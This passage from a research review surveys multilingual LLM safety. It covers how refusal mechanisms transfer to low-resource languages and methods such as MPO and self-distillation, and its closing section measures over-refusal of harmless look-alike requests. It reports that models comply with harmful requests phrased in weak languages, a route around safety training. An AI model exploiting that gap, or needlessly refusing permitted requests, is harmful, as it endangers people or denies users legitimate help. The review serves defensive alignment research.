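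The choice of languages explains part of the conflict. In *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, Ivanova (2026) points out that only one of the 14 languages, Yoruba, is clearly low-resource. Ivanova added tests of Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik on Qwen2.5-14B. The separation score in the table is near 0 when harmful and harmless requests overlap inside the model and near 1 when they are far apart.

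| Language | Separation score | Harmful requests not refused (%) | The same after adding the English direction (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.356 | 4.9 | – |
| Belarusian | 0.169 | 24.7 | 1 |
| Yoruba | 0.085 | 61.5 | – |
| Tajik | 0.065 | 92.0 | 43 |
| Bashkir | 0.046 | 87.9 | 41 |

Only the Belarusian direction was nearly parallel to the English one. The Bashkir direction was at right angles to the English direction at the layer used for the comparison but more similar to it at later layers, and the Tajik direction was more similar at earlier layers. A comparison at a single layer, like the main one in LoDNA, can therefore miss some of what two languages share.

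### A shared mechanism that gets too little signal

The two findings would be consistent if all languages used the same refusal mechanism, but requests in weaker languages activated it too weakly to cause a refusal. Suppose harmful requests in English score about 10 along the refusal direction, harmless ones score about 2, and the model declines anything above 6. If the corresponding scores in Swahili are 5 and 1, the direction still separates the two groups, but the model answers both.

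In *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026) tested three models in 23 languages. The models declined 87.9% of harmful requests in high-resource languages but only 43.9% in low-resource ones. The researchers used ten high-resource languages to calculate a direction in the models' internal representations that separates harmful from harmless requests, and it still separated them well in most of the other languages. But harmful requests scored lower on this direction in low-resource languages, and the researchers had to add more of it there to get the most refusals.

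They then built a small classifier to identify which requests need a stronger signal, and adjusted it with 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples in each low-resource language. This raised refusals of harmful requests in those languages from 43.9% to 67.2% without changing the model's weights. Refusals of harmless requests also rose, from 9.8% to 12.7%.

A weak signal does not explain all the remaining failures. Of the harmful requests that Qwen2.5-7B still answered, 68% had been correctly classified and given the extra signal. The figure was about 50% for Llama and 6% for Gemma. Either the added signal was still too small for those requests, or something later in the model prevented the refusal.

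Adding the English direction is also a limited test of whether languages share the mechanism. *Latent Space Refusal Anchoring for Low-Resource African Languages* (2026) used only English activations to restore refusals in Igala, Igbo, Hausa and Yoruba on four models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, although the method failed in some predictable cases. Hausa was among the languages with the weakest link to English in LoDNA, which is compatible with the restored refusals because the researchers, not the request, supplied the English signal. The experiment shows that a model can turn an English signal into a refusal in Hausa, but not that a harmful request in Hausa produces such a signal.

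### Harmless requests that look harmful

The harmless requests in the study by Aziz and colleagues were obviously harmless and worded quite differently from the harmful ones, so a model might separate the two groups by style or topic without recognising harm. Balani and Panda tested this in *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide* (2026) by training a classifier on English activations and applying it to nine other languages. One test used ordinary harmless instructions, and the other used harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, taken from the public XSTest dataset.

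The table gives the chance that the classifier scores a random harmful request above a random harmless one. Guessing would give 0.5.

| Language | Qwen2.5-7B, ordinary | Qwen2.5-7B, look-alikes | Aya Expanse 8B, ordinary | Aya Expanse 8B, look-alikes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.989 | 0.995 |
| Hindi | 1.000 | 0.931 | 0.999 | 0.980 |
| Telugu | 0.998 | 0.791 | 0.977 | 0.804 |
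| Swahili | 0.991 | 0.786 | 0.983 | 0.767 |
| Amharic | 0.977 | 0.561 | 0.912 | 0.547 |

Every language looks well protected when tested with ordinary instructions, but with look-alikes the classifier does little better than guessing in Amharic. Translation quality does not fully explain the losses, because Telugu lost five to ten times as much as Arabic and Vietnamese even though the three translations were of similar measured quality. The number of tokens per word accounts for perhaps half of the link between a language's resources and its losses, though nine languages are too few to separate the causes.

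Balani and Panda conclude that the model's representation of harm gets weaker, as well as its tendency to act on that representation, but their test has some weaknesses. The harmful requests also changed between the two conditions, and the paper at one point describes them as safe, which is probably a slip. They chose the layer that worked best in English, so they may have missed a stronger signal in another layer for Amharic.

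If the model can't distinguish a harmful request from a similar harmless one in Amharic, training it to refuse more strongly will make it refuse both. Adding harmless Amharic requests, paired with similar harmful ones, to the training data would address the problem more directly, though Balani and Panda did not train a model on such pairs.

### Recognising harm and producing a refusal

In *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, Kompella and Mahajan (2026) studied a model with better coverage of its languages, Sarvam-30B, which is an open reasoning model built for English and major Indian languages. They compared harmful requests with closely matched harmless ones in English, Hindi, Bengali, Punjabi, Tamil and Malayalam. In the middle of the model, the direction separating harmful from harmless requests in English had a cosine of about 0.90 with the corresponding directions in the Indian languages.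 The English direction had a length of 37.4, compared with 22 to 25 for the others. The directions are nearly parallel, but the signal outside English is only about 60% to 65% as strong, as the weak-signal explanation predicts.

The step that produces the refusal was less similar across languages. It came late in the model, and its direction was almost at right angles to the direction for harm. Sarvam sends each token through a few of its 128 "experts", which are separate groups of weights. At the middle layer, five to seven of the ten experts most closely linked to harm in English were also among the top ten in each Indian language, but at the last layer at most two were.

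When the researchers strengthened the direction for harm each time the model generated a token, the model refused 65% of the harmful requests it had previously answered and only 4% of the harmless ones. Strengthening it once, before the model began generating, had no lasting effect. These results come from small samples and mostly from one model, but they suggest that a model can recognize harm in the same way across languages even if some of the steps from recognition to refusal differ.

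The weak-signal explanation therefore fits languages that a model handles fairly well, such as Belarusian in Qwen or Hindi in Sarvam. It fits Amharic and Bashkir less well, because in those languages the direction differs from the English one or the model barely separates harmful from harmless requests. No study has applied all these measurements to the same languages and models, so the boundary between the two groups is unclear.

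### An English direction in Arabic, and the reverse

*Turning the Spell Around* (Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues, 2025) tested transfer both ways between English and Arabic. Its method, Rank-One Safety Injection (ROSI), makes a small permanent change to the model's weights that pushes activations towards refusal. ROSI needs no further training and calculates the refusal direction from only about 50 harmful and 50 harmless requests. The team calculated one direction from English requests and another from machine-translated Arabic ones, then tested each in both languages.

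| Model | Test language | Original (harmful requests declined, %) | English direction (harmful requests declined, %) | Arabic direction (harmful requests declined, %) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | English | 79.5 | 92.7 | 92.0 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Arabic | 71.8 | 86.7 | 84.7 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | English | 95.8 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Arabic | 98.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Yi-6B | English | 81.3 | 99.5 | 100.0 |
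| Yi-6B | Arabic | 34.6 | 77.8 | 50.9 |

The English and Arabic directions work about equally well for Llama. Qwen already declined nearly everything, so we can learn little from it. Yi is the most informative case, because the Arabic direction raised its refusals in English to 100% but helped much less in Arabic than the English direction did. The Arabic direction must therefore contain a usable safety signal. A weaker response to Arabic requests could explain part of this result, but not why the English direction works better than the Arabic one on Arabic requests.

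The judge, Llama Guard 3, does not officially support Arabic, so the Arabic figures are less certain. The team also tested harmless requests only in English, so it is unknown how many harmless Arabic requests the modified models would refuse.

### Safety neurons and safety pathways

A direction summarises the activations of a whole layer. Two related studies instead looked for the individual parts of a model that matter most for refusal. Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Transfers Safety?*, use "neuron" to mean one row or column of the weight matrices in the attention layers, which pass information between tokens. They identify the shared safety neurons in three steps:

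1. For each language, they estimate how much each neuron affects the model's output on 802 harmful requests, and keep the top 3% in each layer.
2. They repeat this with 1,000 ordinary requests and remove every neuron that is also in the top 3% there. More than 90% of the two groups overlap, so few neurons remain.
3. They compare the rest with the English safety neurons. Those that appear in both languages are the shared ones.

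Languages with more shared neurons tended to have a lower attack success rate (ASR).

Miao and colleagues instead look for connected neurons in the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately. They first find safety neurons by a similar subtraction, then link two neurons in neighbouring layers if both tend to be active on harmful requests but not on ordinary ones, or if changing the first alters the second more than expected by chance. The linked neurons form a safety pathway, and the links a language has in common with English form its shared pathway.

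Both teams then use supervised fine-tuning (SFT) to update only the English safety neurons or pathways, training on harmful questions and safe answers in English and in translation. Zhang and colleagues adjust 0.51% to 0.57% of the model's parameters, and Miao and colleagues 0.46% to 0.71%. These methods change which weights are updated, whereas methods that train on the gap between languages change what the model learns from.

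Zhang and colleagues also trained on the English data alone. The table shows average ASR on MultiJail and on AdvBench-x, a translated version of AdvBench.

| Model | Test | Before (ASR, %) | English data only (ASR, %) | English and target languages (ASR, %) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | AdvBench-x | 7.77 | 42.88 | 0.33 |
| Gemma-2-9B | MultiJail | 10.93 | 23.49 | 1.59 |
| Qwen3-8B | AdvBench-x | 15.60 | 12.20 | 1.13 |
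| Qwen3-8B | MultiJail | 19.86 | 21.72 | 8.75 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | AdvBench-x | 30.22 | 7.22 | 0.22 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | MultiJail | 31.47 | 10.98 | 2.22 |

Adding the target languages gave the lowest ASR every time, while the effect of English data alone varied widely between models. The sharp rise for Gemma is not a general property of that model. When Miao and colleagues trained its pathways on English data, its ASR on AdvBench-x fell from 3.80% to 1.16%, and adding other languages lowered it to 0.19%.

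The apparent rise in Qwen3-8B's ASR on MultiJail after training on English data may be a labelling error. The starting figures for the two tests look swapped, since MultiJail has the higher one elsewhere in the paper. If so, English data left ASR almost unchanged at about 23%, which would match the small change in the table above.

The mixed data also contains more examples, so language is not the only difference. The choice of neurons matters too. When Zhang and colleagues trained the same number of randomly chosen neurons on the mixed data, Llama's ASR on MultiJail fell only to 13.06%, compared with 2.22% for the safety neurons. But for Gemma, training random neurons on mixed data gave a much lower ASR (5.12%) than training safety neurons on English data (23.49%). Some of the paper's figures for rival methods are identical for different models, which makes its comparisons with those methods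 less reliable.

Miao and colleagues offer a mathematical reason why shared parts alone do not guarantee transfer. Let $g_{\text{en}}$ and $g_{\ell}$ be the gradients of the safety loss in English and in another language on the shared weights. A gradient shows how the loss changes as each weight changes. After one small training step, the change in the other language's loss is approximately

$$
\Delta L_{\ell} \approx -\eta\left(g_{\ell} \cdot g_{\text{en}} + \alpha \lVert g_{\ell} \rVert^2\right)
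$$

where $\eta$ is the size of the step and $\alpha$ the weight given to data in the other language. The first term is the effect of English data. It helps only if the two languages need similar changes to the shared weights. The second term is the effect of data in the language itself, and it can never be negative.

Suppose two shared weights have gradients of (2, 1) in English and (1, −3) in Bengali. The first term is 2 − 3 = −1, so English data alone would slightly increase the loss in Bengali. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the second term adds 0.5 × 10 = 5, and the Bengali loss falls. The formula describes loss, not ASR, and covers only one small step. But it shows how English data could help one language and harm another even when both use the same pathway.

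Training data in other languages can still make a model safer in a language missing from that data. When Zhang and colleagues trained Llama without Bengali, the attack success rate in Bengali, averaged over the two tests, fell from about 69% to 14%. With Bengali included, it fell to about 3%.

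## Training methods that use English safety as the teacher

Safe answers in many languages are expensive to produce, and their quality is uneven. Translation adds errors, and preference training is sensitive to them. Several recent methods therefore take part of the training signal from the model's own behaviour in English, where it is usually safest.

### Matching the English reward gap

Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *MPO*, measure how strongly a model prefers a safe answer to an unsafe one. They call this the reward gap:

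$$
RG = \frac{1}{|y_w|}\log \pi(y_w \mid x) - \frac{1}{|y_l|}\log \pi(y_l \mid x)
$$

Here $x$ is the question, $y_w$ the safe answer, $y_l$ the unsafe one, and $|y|$ the number of tokens in an answer. The team measured the gap on 100 questions from PKU-SafeRLHF, a public set of English preference pairs, and on Google's translations of those questions.

| Language | Llama-3.1-8B (reward gap) | Llama-3.1-8B (ASR, %) | Qwen2.5-7B (reward gap) | Qwen2.5-7B (ASR, %) |
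|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.58 | 9 | 1.87 | 13 |
| Chinese | 0.36 | 22 | 1.81 | 9 |
| Arabic | 0.60 | 15 | 0.78 | 20 |
| Korean | 0.29 | 50 | 0.69 | 21 |
| Bengali | 0.04 | 55 | 0.14 | 69 |
| Swahili | 0.05 | 57 | 0.20 | 98 |

A gap of 1.58 means that Llama gives tokens in the safe English answer about 4.9 times the probability of tokens in the unsafe one, on geometric average. In Swahili the ratio is 1.05. Languages with smaller gaps tend to have a higher attack success rate (ASR), though the two rankings don't match exactly.

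MPO, short for multilingual reward gap optimization, trains the other languages to match the English gap. Its loss has two parts:

$$
L = \mathbb{E}\big[(\beta\, RG^{\text{target}} - RG^{\text{en}})^2\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[\lVert h^{\text{en}} - h^{\text{en}}_{\text{ref}} \rVert^2\big]
$$

The first part compares the gap in the target language with the English gap for the same question. The English gap comes from a frozen copy of the original model, so it stays constant during training. The second part keeps the model's activations for English questions, $h^{\text{en}}$, close to what they were before training. The scaling factor $\beta$ was 1 for Llama and 1.5 for the other two models in the main experiments.

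Suppose an English refusal has 10 tokens and a log-probability of −5, while the harmful answer has 100 tokens and a log-probability of −208. The averages per token are −0.50 and −2.08, so the gap is 1.58. In Swahili, the refusal has 20 tokens and a log-probability of −36, while the harmful answer has 100 tokens and a log-probability of −185. The averages are −1.80 and −1.85, so the gap is 0.05. With $\beta = 1$, the first part of the loss is (0.05 − 1.58)², or 2.34. If training widens the Swahili gap to 1.00, this part falls to 0.34.

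Without the division by length, the two gaps would be 203 and 149, which would look like an overwhelming preference for refusing simply because long answers have low probabilities. When the team removed the division, training raised Llama's average ASR on MultiJail from 31.9% to 45.1%.

Unlike MPO, direct preference optimization (DPO) has no target gap. It compares each answer with the reference model, so every language starts at zero and the loss doesn't reflect that Swahili starts behind English. DPO's loss also keeps falling as the difference between the two answers grows, though more and more slowly. MPO's loss rises once the gap passes its target, which is two thirds of the English gap when $\beta = 1.5$. In the example, a Swahili gap of 2.50 would give a loss of 0.85. An appendix to the paper describes the opposite effect, but a squared loss is lowest at its target.

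MPO still needs answers in every language. The model itself wrote refusals to 100 harmful English questions, and the team paired each refusal with an unsafe answer from PKU-SafeRLHF. The team then used Google Translate to translate the questions and both answers into six languages, making 700 pairs including the English ones. It trained every method it compared with MPO on the same pairs.

The table shows results on six MultiJail languages, including English. Zhao and colleagues count irrelevant answers as successful attacks, so these figures are higher than the share of harmful answers alone.

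| Model | Before (ASR, %) | SFT (ASR, %) | DPO (ASR, %) | MPO (ASR, %) | Swahili only: before → DPO → MPO (ASR, %) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 31.9 | 22.3 | 14.7 | 6.0 | 37.8 → 37.1 → 10.8 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 11.0 | 10.1 | 10.6 | 6.8 | 14.6 → 13.3 → 7.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 37.6 | 35.2 | 36.0 | 30.3 | 98.1 → 98.7 → 92.4 |

For Llama, DPO helped a lot in most languages but hardly at all in Swahili, where MPO removed most of the failures. Qwen remained very weak in Swahili because its answers were often unrelated to the question. General ability changed little. Llama's average score fell from 48.5% to 47.9% on a multilingual test of knowledge and rose from 52.1% to 55.5% on school mathematics.

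MPO also worked well with poor translations. The team translated the data with three versions of the same translation system, from small to large, and MPO had the lowest ASR with each. Results for DPO and the other methods varied much more.

One experiment casts doubt on how much the English signal itself contributes. Zhao and colleagues replaced each question's English gap with a constant 1.58, the average English gap in the training data. This gave an ASR of 5.1%, slightly lower than MPO's 6.0%, and an average conversation score of 5.17 out of 10 instead of 5.25. They describe this as a limited gain and conclude that a separate target for each question works better, but the two results are almost the same.

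The size of the target mattered far more. ASR rose to 56.9% with a target of 0.1 and fell to 2.1% with a target of 2.0, though the higher target also lowered the conversation score to 4.47. English may therefore help mainly by providing a reasonable target.

### Self-distillation from English

Distillation trains one model, the student, to imitate the output of another, the teacher. In self-distillation, the same model plays both parts. In *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation*, Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026) give the teacher extra information that makes it behave more safely. Their method, MSD, needs translated questions but no prepared answers, even in English.

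For a harmful question in Bengali, one training step works as follows:

1. The student receives only the Bengali question.
2. The teacher receives the Bengali question, its English version, and an instruction to reason in English and then answer in Bengali.
3. One of the two writes an answer.
4. At each position in that answer, both give a probability to every possible next token.
5. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. The teacher stays frozen.

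The difference between the two sets of probabilities is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when they are identical:

$$
L = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \tilde{w}_t \sum_{v} p_S(v)\log\frac{p_S(v)}{p_T(v)}
$$

Here $n$ is the length of the answer, $v$ runs over all possible next tokens at position $t$, $p_S$ and $p_T$ are the student's and teacher's probabilities, and $\tilde{w}_t$ is a weight. Suppose only two tokens are possible at the start of an answer, one that begins a refusal and one that begins to comply. If the student's probabilities for them are 20% and 80% and the teacher's are 90% and 10%, the divergence is about 1.36.

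In the on-policy version, the student writes the answer in step 3, and the teacher shows which token should have come next at each point, including after the student has begun to comply. This corrects mistakes the student actually makes. In the off-policy version, the teacher writes the answer, and the student learns to follow a good example from beginning to end, so it may get little practice at recovering from its own bad openings.

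The weights put more emphasis on tokens that matter for safety. Before rescaling, each one is a product of two factors:

$$
w_t = \left(1 - \frac{H_t}{\log 32}\right)\big(1 - p_S(y_t^*)\big)
$$

$H_t$ is the entropy of the teacher's distribution over its 32 most likely tokens, which measures its uncertainty, and $y_t^*$ is the teacher's most likely token. The weight is large when the teacher's entropy is low and the student gives $y_t^*$ a low probability. In the example above, the first factor is about 0.91 and the second is 0.80, so the weight is 0.73. At a later position where the teacher's entropy is the same but the student gives $y_t^*$ a probability of 95%, the weight is 0.05. The team rescales the weights so that they average 1 within each answer.

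The formula doesn't refer to safety, so the team checked which tokens it weights most heavily. Without access to the token weights, GPT-4o marked the parts of 1,000 answers that expressed a refusal or a judgement of harm. Tokens in those parts had about 1.6 to 1.7 times the average weight of the others. Weighting lowered the on-policy ASR on MultiJail from 3.3% to 2.0% for Llama-3-8B and from 11.1% to 10.0% for Qwen3-8B, so most of the improvement comes from the basic set-up.

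Qin and colleagues took their training questions from XSafety, using only English, Chinese, Arabic and Bengali. They tested on all ten MultiJail languages and again counted unusable answers as successful attacks.

| Model | Before (ASR, %) | DPO (ASR, %) | MPO (ASR, %) | MSD, off-policy (ASR, %) | MSD, on-policy (ASR, %) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20.3 | 14.1 | 14.9 | 10.4 | 5.9 |
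| Qwen3-8B | 21.7 | 19.5 | 12.4 | 9.9 | 10.0 |
| Llama-2-7B | 22.0 | 18.7 | 19.7 | 8.9 | 2.5 |
| Llama-3-8B | 21.2 | 8.4 | 11.8 | 2.9 | 2.0 |

Both versions outperformed every rival method on average. The on-policy version did much better than the off-policy version for two of the models and about as well for Qwen3-8B. Some of the largest gains were in languages without training data. For Llama-3-8B, on-policy training lowered ASR from 69.5% to 4.1% in Swahili and from 39.4% to 5.1% in Javanese.

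MPO looks weaker here than in its developers' own tests, since it did worse than DPO on three of the four models. But it did better than DPO on three of the four in a second test, made from PKU-SafeRLHF questions. The training data was also less favourable to MPO, because GPT-4o wrote both answers in each pair, whereas Zhao and colleagues had used the target model's own refusals, and because the data left out six of the ten test languages.

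Off-policy training lowered Qwen3-8B's ASR in Swahili only from 94.9% to 63.8%. Most of the remaining 63.8% was unusable text, which made up 57.1% of answers, while 6.7% of answers were harmful. English guidance can't teach a model to write a language it has barely learned. In one published example, the trained model's English reasoning identifies a request as harmful, but its Swahili answer is incoherent.

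The team measured general ability with multilingual tests of knowledge, in 15 languages, and of school mathematics, in 11.

| Training | Qwen3-8B, knowledge (accuracy, %) | Qwen3-8B, mathematics (accuracy, %) | Llama-3-8B, knowledge (accuracy, %) | Llama-3-8B, mathematics (accuracy, %) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.7 | 64.9 | 48.2 | 56.0 |
| SFT | 59.2 | 73.4 | 17.7 | 20.8 |
| DPO | 65.2 | 65.4 | 41.5 | 53.1 |
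| MPO | 64.8 | 64.6 | 47.9 | 54.3 |
| MSD, off-policy | 66.9 | 75.5 | 46.6 | 55.9 |
| MSD, on-policy | 66.8 | 74.0 | 48.2 | 58.1 |

On-policy self-distillation preserved both abilities, and Qwen3-8B seemed to improve at mathematics, though probably not all of the gain came from better reasoning. Before training, the model solved 51.6% of the problems in English but 84.4% in Spanish, which suggests that the form of its English answers was lowering its score.

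The results depend on what extra information the teacher gets. For Llama-3-8B, on-policy ASR was 2.0% when the teacher had both the English question and the instruction to reason in English, 7.0% with the question alone and 8.0% with the instruction alone. Giving the teacher a ready-made refusal instead raised ASR to 11.6% and reduced accuracy on the knowledge test to 18.6%. Qin and colleagues suggest that the student then learns a shortcut to refusal instead of the judgement behind it.

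Self-distillation's measured safety advantage over rDPO, a variant of DPO designed for noisy labels, depends on the judge. GPT-4o, which judged the main results, gave Llama-3-8B an ASR of 6.4% on the PKU-SafeRLHF questions after rDPO training, and 1.2% and 1.8% after the two versions of self-distillation. GPT-5.5 scored the same answers at 1.4%, 1.2% and 1.7%, which is almost no difference. Self-distillation still had a clear advantage in general ability, because rDPO had cut accuracy on the knowledge test from 48.2% to 22.9%. Five people also checked about 2,000 answers from the self-distilled models and agreed with GPT-4o more than 97% of the time, but they read English translations.

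Self-distillation saves the cost of buying answers, but it trains more slowly than DPO. Qin and colleagues estimate that GPT-4o's answers cost $650 for supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and $1,200 for the preference methods, compared with nothing for self-distillation. These figures exclude translating the questions and the training itself. For Llama-3-8B on a single graphics processor, self-distillation took 2.1 hours per pass over the data, compared with 1.35 hours for DPO, because the student has to generate answers as it trains. When every method was limited to 30 minutes of training, self-distillation still had a lower ASR on MultiJail, at 2.7% compared with 11.1% for DPO.

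### Methods that work on the model's representations

Three other methods use what happens inside the model when it processes English. *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Representation-Space Separability* introduces SMO, which measures how far each harmful prompt lies from the region that harmless prompts occupy in the model's representation space. This distance is much larger in English than in low-resource languages, and the gap between the two correlates strongly with attack success rate. SMO uses each example's gap as its training signal. On Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, it brought attack success rates in low-resource languages close to zero, and often to zero.

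SMO's developers attribute unsafe answers to poor separation, whereas Aziz and colleagues attribute them to models recognising harm but failing to refuse. A weak harm signal would fit both explanations, and a method that increases separation could help whichever is right.

In *LASA*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) look for the layer at which meaning is least tied to language. In early layers, the activations for Swahili questions resemble one another whatever the questions are about. In the middle layers, a question's activations resemble those of its translations, and in late layers the activations group by language again. The team measures grouping by meaning and by language with the silhouette score, which is high when items are closer to their own group than to other groups. They pick the layer where the score for meaning exceeds the score for language by the most.

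A small classifier learns to tell harmful from harmless questions at that layer, while the model stays frozen. The model then learns to answer with the classifier's output as an extra input. Yang and colleagues used training data only in English, Chinese and Korean. Averaged over two tests in ten languages, ASR fell from 24.7% to 2.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. In Swahili, Qwen2.5-7B still had an ASR of 13% on MultiJail, compared with 44% to 57% for the six rival methods. The classifier was more accurate in Swahili for models that were more proficient in it, so this method also depends on the model's proficiency in the language.

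Sparse weight editing, from Liang, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Multilingual Safety Alignment Via Sparse Weight Editing*, changes the weights in one calculation, without training. It first finds the neurons that respond most differently to harmful and harmless questions. It then solves for the change in their weights, $\Delta W$, that makes harmful questions in a low-resource language activate them as the English versions do:

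$$
\min_{\Delta W}\; \lVert X_{\text{low}}\Delta W - D \rVert^2 + \gamma \lVert X_{\text{safe}}\Delta W \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert \Delta W \rVert^2
$$

$X_{\text{low}}$ and $X_{\text{safe}}$ hold the model's activations for harmful low-resource questions and for harmless questions, and $D$ is the difference from the English pattern. The second term penalizes any effect on harmless questions, and the third keeps the change small. Their weights are $\gamma$ and $\lambda$. A limit on the rank of $\Delta W$ keeps the change simple. Because every term is a square, standard matrix algebra gives the best solution directly.

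For Llama-3.2-1B, the edit cut the share of unsafe answers in six languages from 28.5% to 19.8%. Liang and colleagues lowered it to 15.6% by combining the edit with MPO. Alone, the edit was less effective than MPO on all five Qwen models, and it made both Llama models slightly less safe in Hebrew. It is therefore more useful as a low-compute addition to training than as a replacement for it.

### What each method still requires

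These methods differ in which expense they remove. *Align Once, Benefit Multilingually*, also in the table, adds a term to an existing safety-training process in one language. The term makes the model's representations of a prompt and its translations point in the same direction.

| Method | Questions | Answers | What the model must already do |
|---|---|---|---|
| MPO | Translated into each target language | Safe and unsafe, in English and each target language | Clearly prefer safe answers in English |
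| MSD | Translated into the training languages | None prepared in advance | Reason safely in English and write the target language |
| LASA | In a few languages, labelled harmful or harmless | Good and bad examples in those languages | Understand the target language |
| Sparse weight editing | Harmful and harmless, translated | None | Have a distinct English response to harm |
| *Align Once, Benefit Multilingually* | Translated prompts | Whatever the existing process uses | Represent similar meanings in a comparable way |

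SMO needs harmful and harmless prompts in English and the target language to measure the difference between them, and a clear separation in English.

Self-distillation suits a developer who can get good translations of questions but not of answers. A mistranslated question still harms training, because the teacher works from the English version while the student receives a different question. LASA is the most attractive method for a language with no safety data, provided the model understands that language. MPO needs the most data per question, but its main experiments used only 100 questions.

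### Passing on English mistakes

A model that learns from its own English behaviour can also inherit its English mistakes. Zhao and colleagues replaced English with other languages as the teacher. With Arabic, Llama's average ASR on MultiJail fell from 31.9% to 17.0%, a smaller drop than with English. With Swahili it rose to 44.5%, and with Bengali to 58.2%. These increases follow from the loss, which trains the model to match the teacher's gap between safe and unsafe answers. When that gap is nearly zero, the model learns to be almost indifferent between them.

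English is not always the best teacher. For Qwen2.5-7B, which is strong in both English and Chinese, MPO reached 30.3% with Chinese as the teacher (lower is better). With English it reached 35.6%, hardly better than DPO's 36.0%. In self-distillation with Qwen3-8B, however, English did slightly better than Chinese, so a developer would have to test candidate teacher languages on their own model.

Qin and colleagues acknowledge that a student may inherit or even amplify its teacher's failures. Even with the English information, their teachers gave unsafe or unusable answers to between 0.3% and 5.8% of MultiJail questions. A student can do better than its teacher, as on-policy training brought Llama-3-8B's rate to 2.0% when its teacher's was 3.8%. But the method has no way to correct a harm that the teacher consistently fails to recognise.

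Harms specific to a culture are the clearest case. In English, the mother's question about her "little monkey" doesn't reveal that the phrase is an insult in Persian. A teacher that reasons in English would probably answer warmly, and the student would learn to do the same. If the student had begun to recognise the insult in Persian, this training could weaken that ability. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* concludes that English-centred safety training captures such variation in context poorly.

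Zhao and colleagues reply that safety guidelines are universal principles. They point out that OpenAI and Meta apply the same usage policies everywhere, so they consider it reasonable to transfer safety behaviour from the dominant language to the rest. They add that they do not mean to impose one culture's standards on others, and they leave aligning models with different cultural values to future work.

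This answer works well for global harms but less well for local ones, because applying a universal rule still requires local knowledge. For example, enforcing the same ban on ethnic insults everywhere requires knowing which words count as insults in each place. The experiments can't show how often this matters, because their main safety tests all began as English questions and are unlikely to include harms that are invisible in English.

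## Costs in needless refusals and lost ability

A model trained to refuse harmful requests may also start to refuse harmless ones, or get worse at tasks unrelated to safety. Both problems can be larger in languages other than English, where developers test least.

### How refusals spread to harmless requests

Most of the words in a harmful request are harmless. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who wants help making a fake testimonial video with actors posing as customers. "Can you help me" and "create a video" are innocent phrases, but the training data matches the whole request with a refusal. The data doesn't show which words made the request harmful, so the model can learn to associate all of them with refusing.

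The team tested this by having GPT-4o remove the harm from training requests. A request about breaking into a filing cabinet and stealing documents became one about opening the cabinet legally. GPT-4o then reworded each harmless version in three steps, moving further from the original each time. The team trained an "uncensored" Llama 3 8B, which rarely refuses, with a loss that has two parts:

$$
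L = \alpha\, L_{\text{refuse}} + (1-\alpha)\, L_{\text{answer}}
$$

The first part covers refusals of harmful requests and the second covers answers to harmless ones. Before training, the model declined 3.6% of the harmless versions. After training on refusals alone ($\alpha = 1$), it declined all of them and 96.4% of the loosest rewordings. With $\alpha = 0.2$, it declined 71.4% and 45.4%, respectively. Refusals became less common as requests differed more from the training text, which suggests the model was reacting to familiar wording and topics.

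*Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) traces the spread of refusals to harmless prompts back to the training steps. A step that makes refusal more likely for one prompt also changes the answers to prompts that the model processes similarly. Throughout safety training, this similarity was high between toxic prompts and harmless ones that only seem toxic, and the refusal rate for the seemingly toxic prompts rose above 20%. The same spread lets a few thousand examples protect against requests that weren't in the training data, so a developer can't prevent it without weakening that protection.

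*Refuse without Refusal* (2026) reports that formulaic openings in safe answers can make a model more sensitive to superficial cues, even when the openings contain no explicit refusal. This is another reason to vary how safe answers begin.

Pairing a harmful request with a similarly worded benign one measures over-refusal directly. In the bullying example from MSafeTemp, the same sentence asks football fans to join either in harassing a referee or in a referee's farewell party. A model should decline only the first request, and one that declines both is probably reacting to the wording they share. Neuwinger and colleagues count over-refusal only on requests that are safe to answer in full, because declining a borderline one is not clearly wrong.

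### What MSafeTemp training cost at each stage

In the supervised fine-tuning (SFT) data for MSafeTemp, harmful questions made up 10.5% of the weight, harmless safety questions 16% and general instructions 73.5%. The model was then trained on its own answers with direct preference optimization (DPO). Each cell in the table gives the result before training, after SFT and after DPO. The harmful requests and benign pairs come from the HarmBench portion. MMLU is a multiple-choice knowledge test, and GSM8K consists of school math problems.

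| Model | Harmful requests (ASR, %) | Benign pairs, English (declined, %) | Benign pairs, other languages (declined, %) | MMLU (accuracy, %) | GSM8K (accuracy, %) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15.9 → 1.7 → 2.0 | 6.4 → 6.4 → 5.8 | 4.5 → 14.1 → 5.3 | 72.0 → 65.2 → 63.6 | 84.0 → 67.9 → 68.5 |
| Olmo-3-7B | 21.5 → 4.3 → 2.9 | 10.3 → 10.3 → 10.1 | 2.7 → 28.4 → 19.8 | 67.1 → 60.6 → 62.3 | 83.0 → 75.6 → 76.2 |
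| Apertus-8B | 10.3 → 3.0 → 1.4 | 20.8 → 10.2 → 6.2 | 10.3 → 13.4 → 6.3 | 61.6 → 60.1 → 61.7 | 63.3 → 50.3 → 51.4 |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 2.3 → 3.0 → 1.3 | 33.0 → 16.4 → 7.7 | 23.2 → 13.5 → 6.0 | 70.2 → 63.1 → 64.0 | 80.2 → 72.8 → 72.4 |

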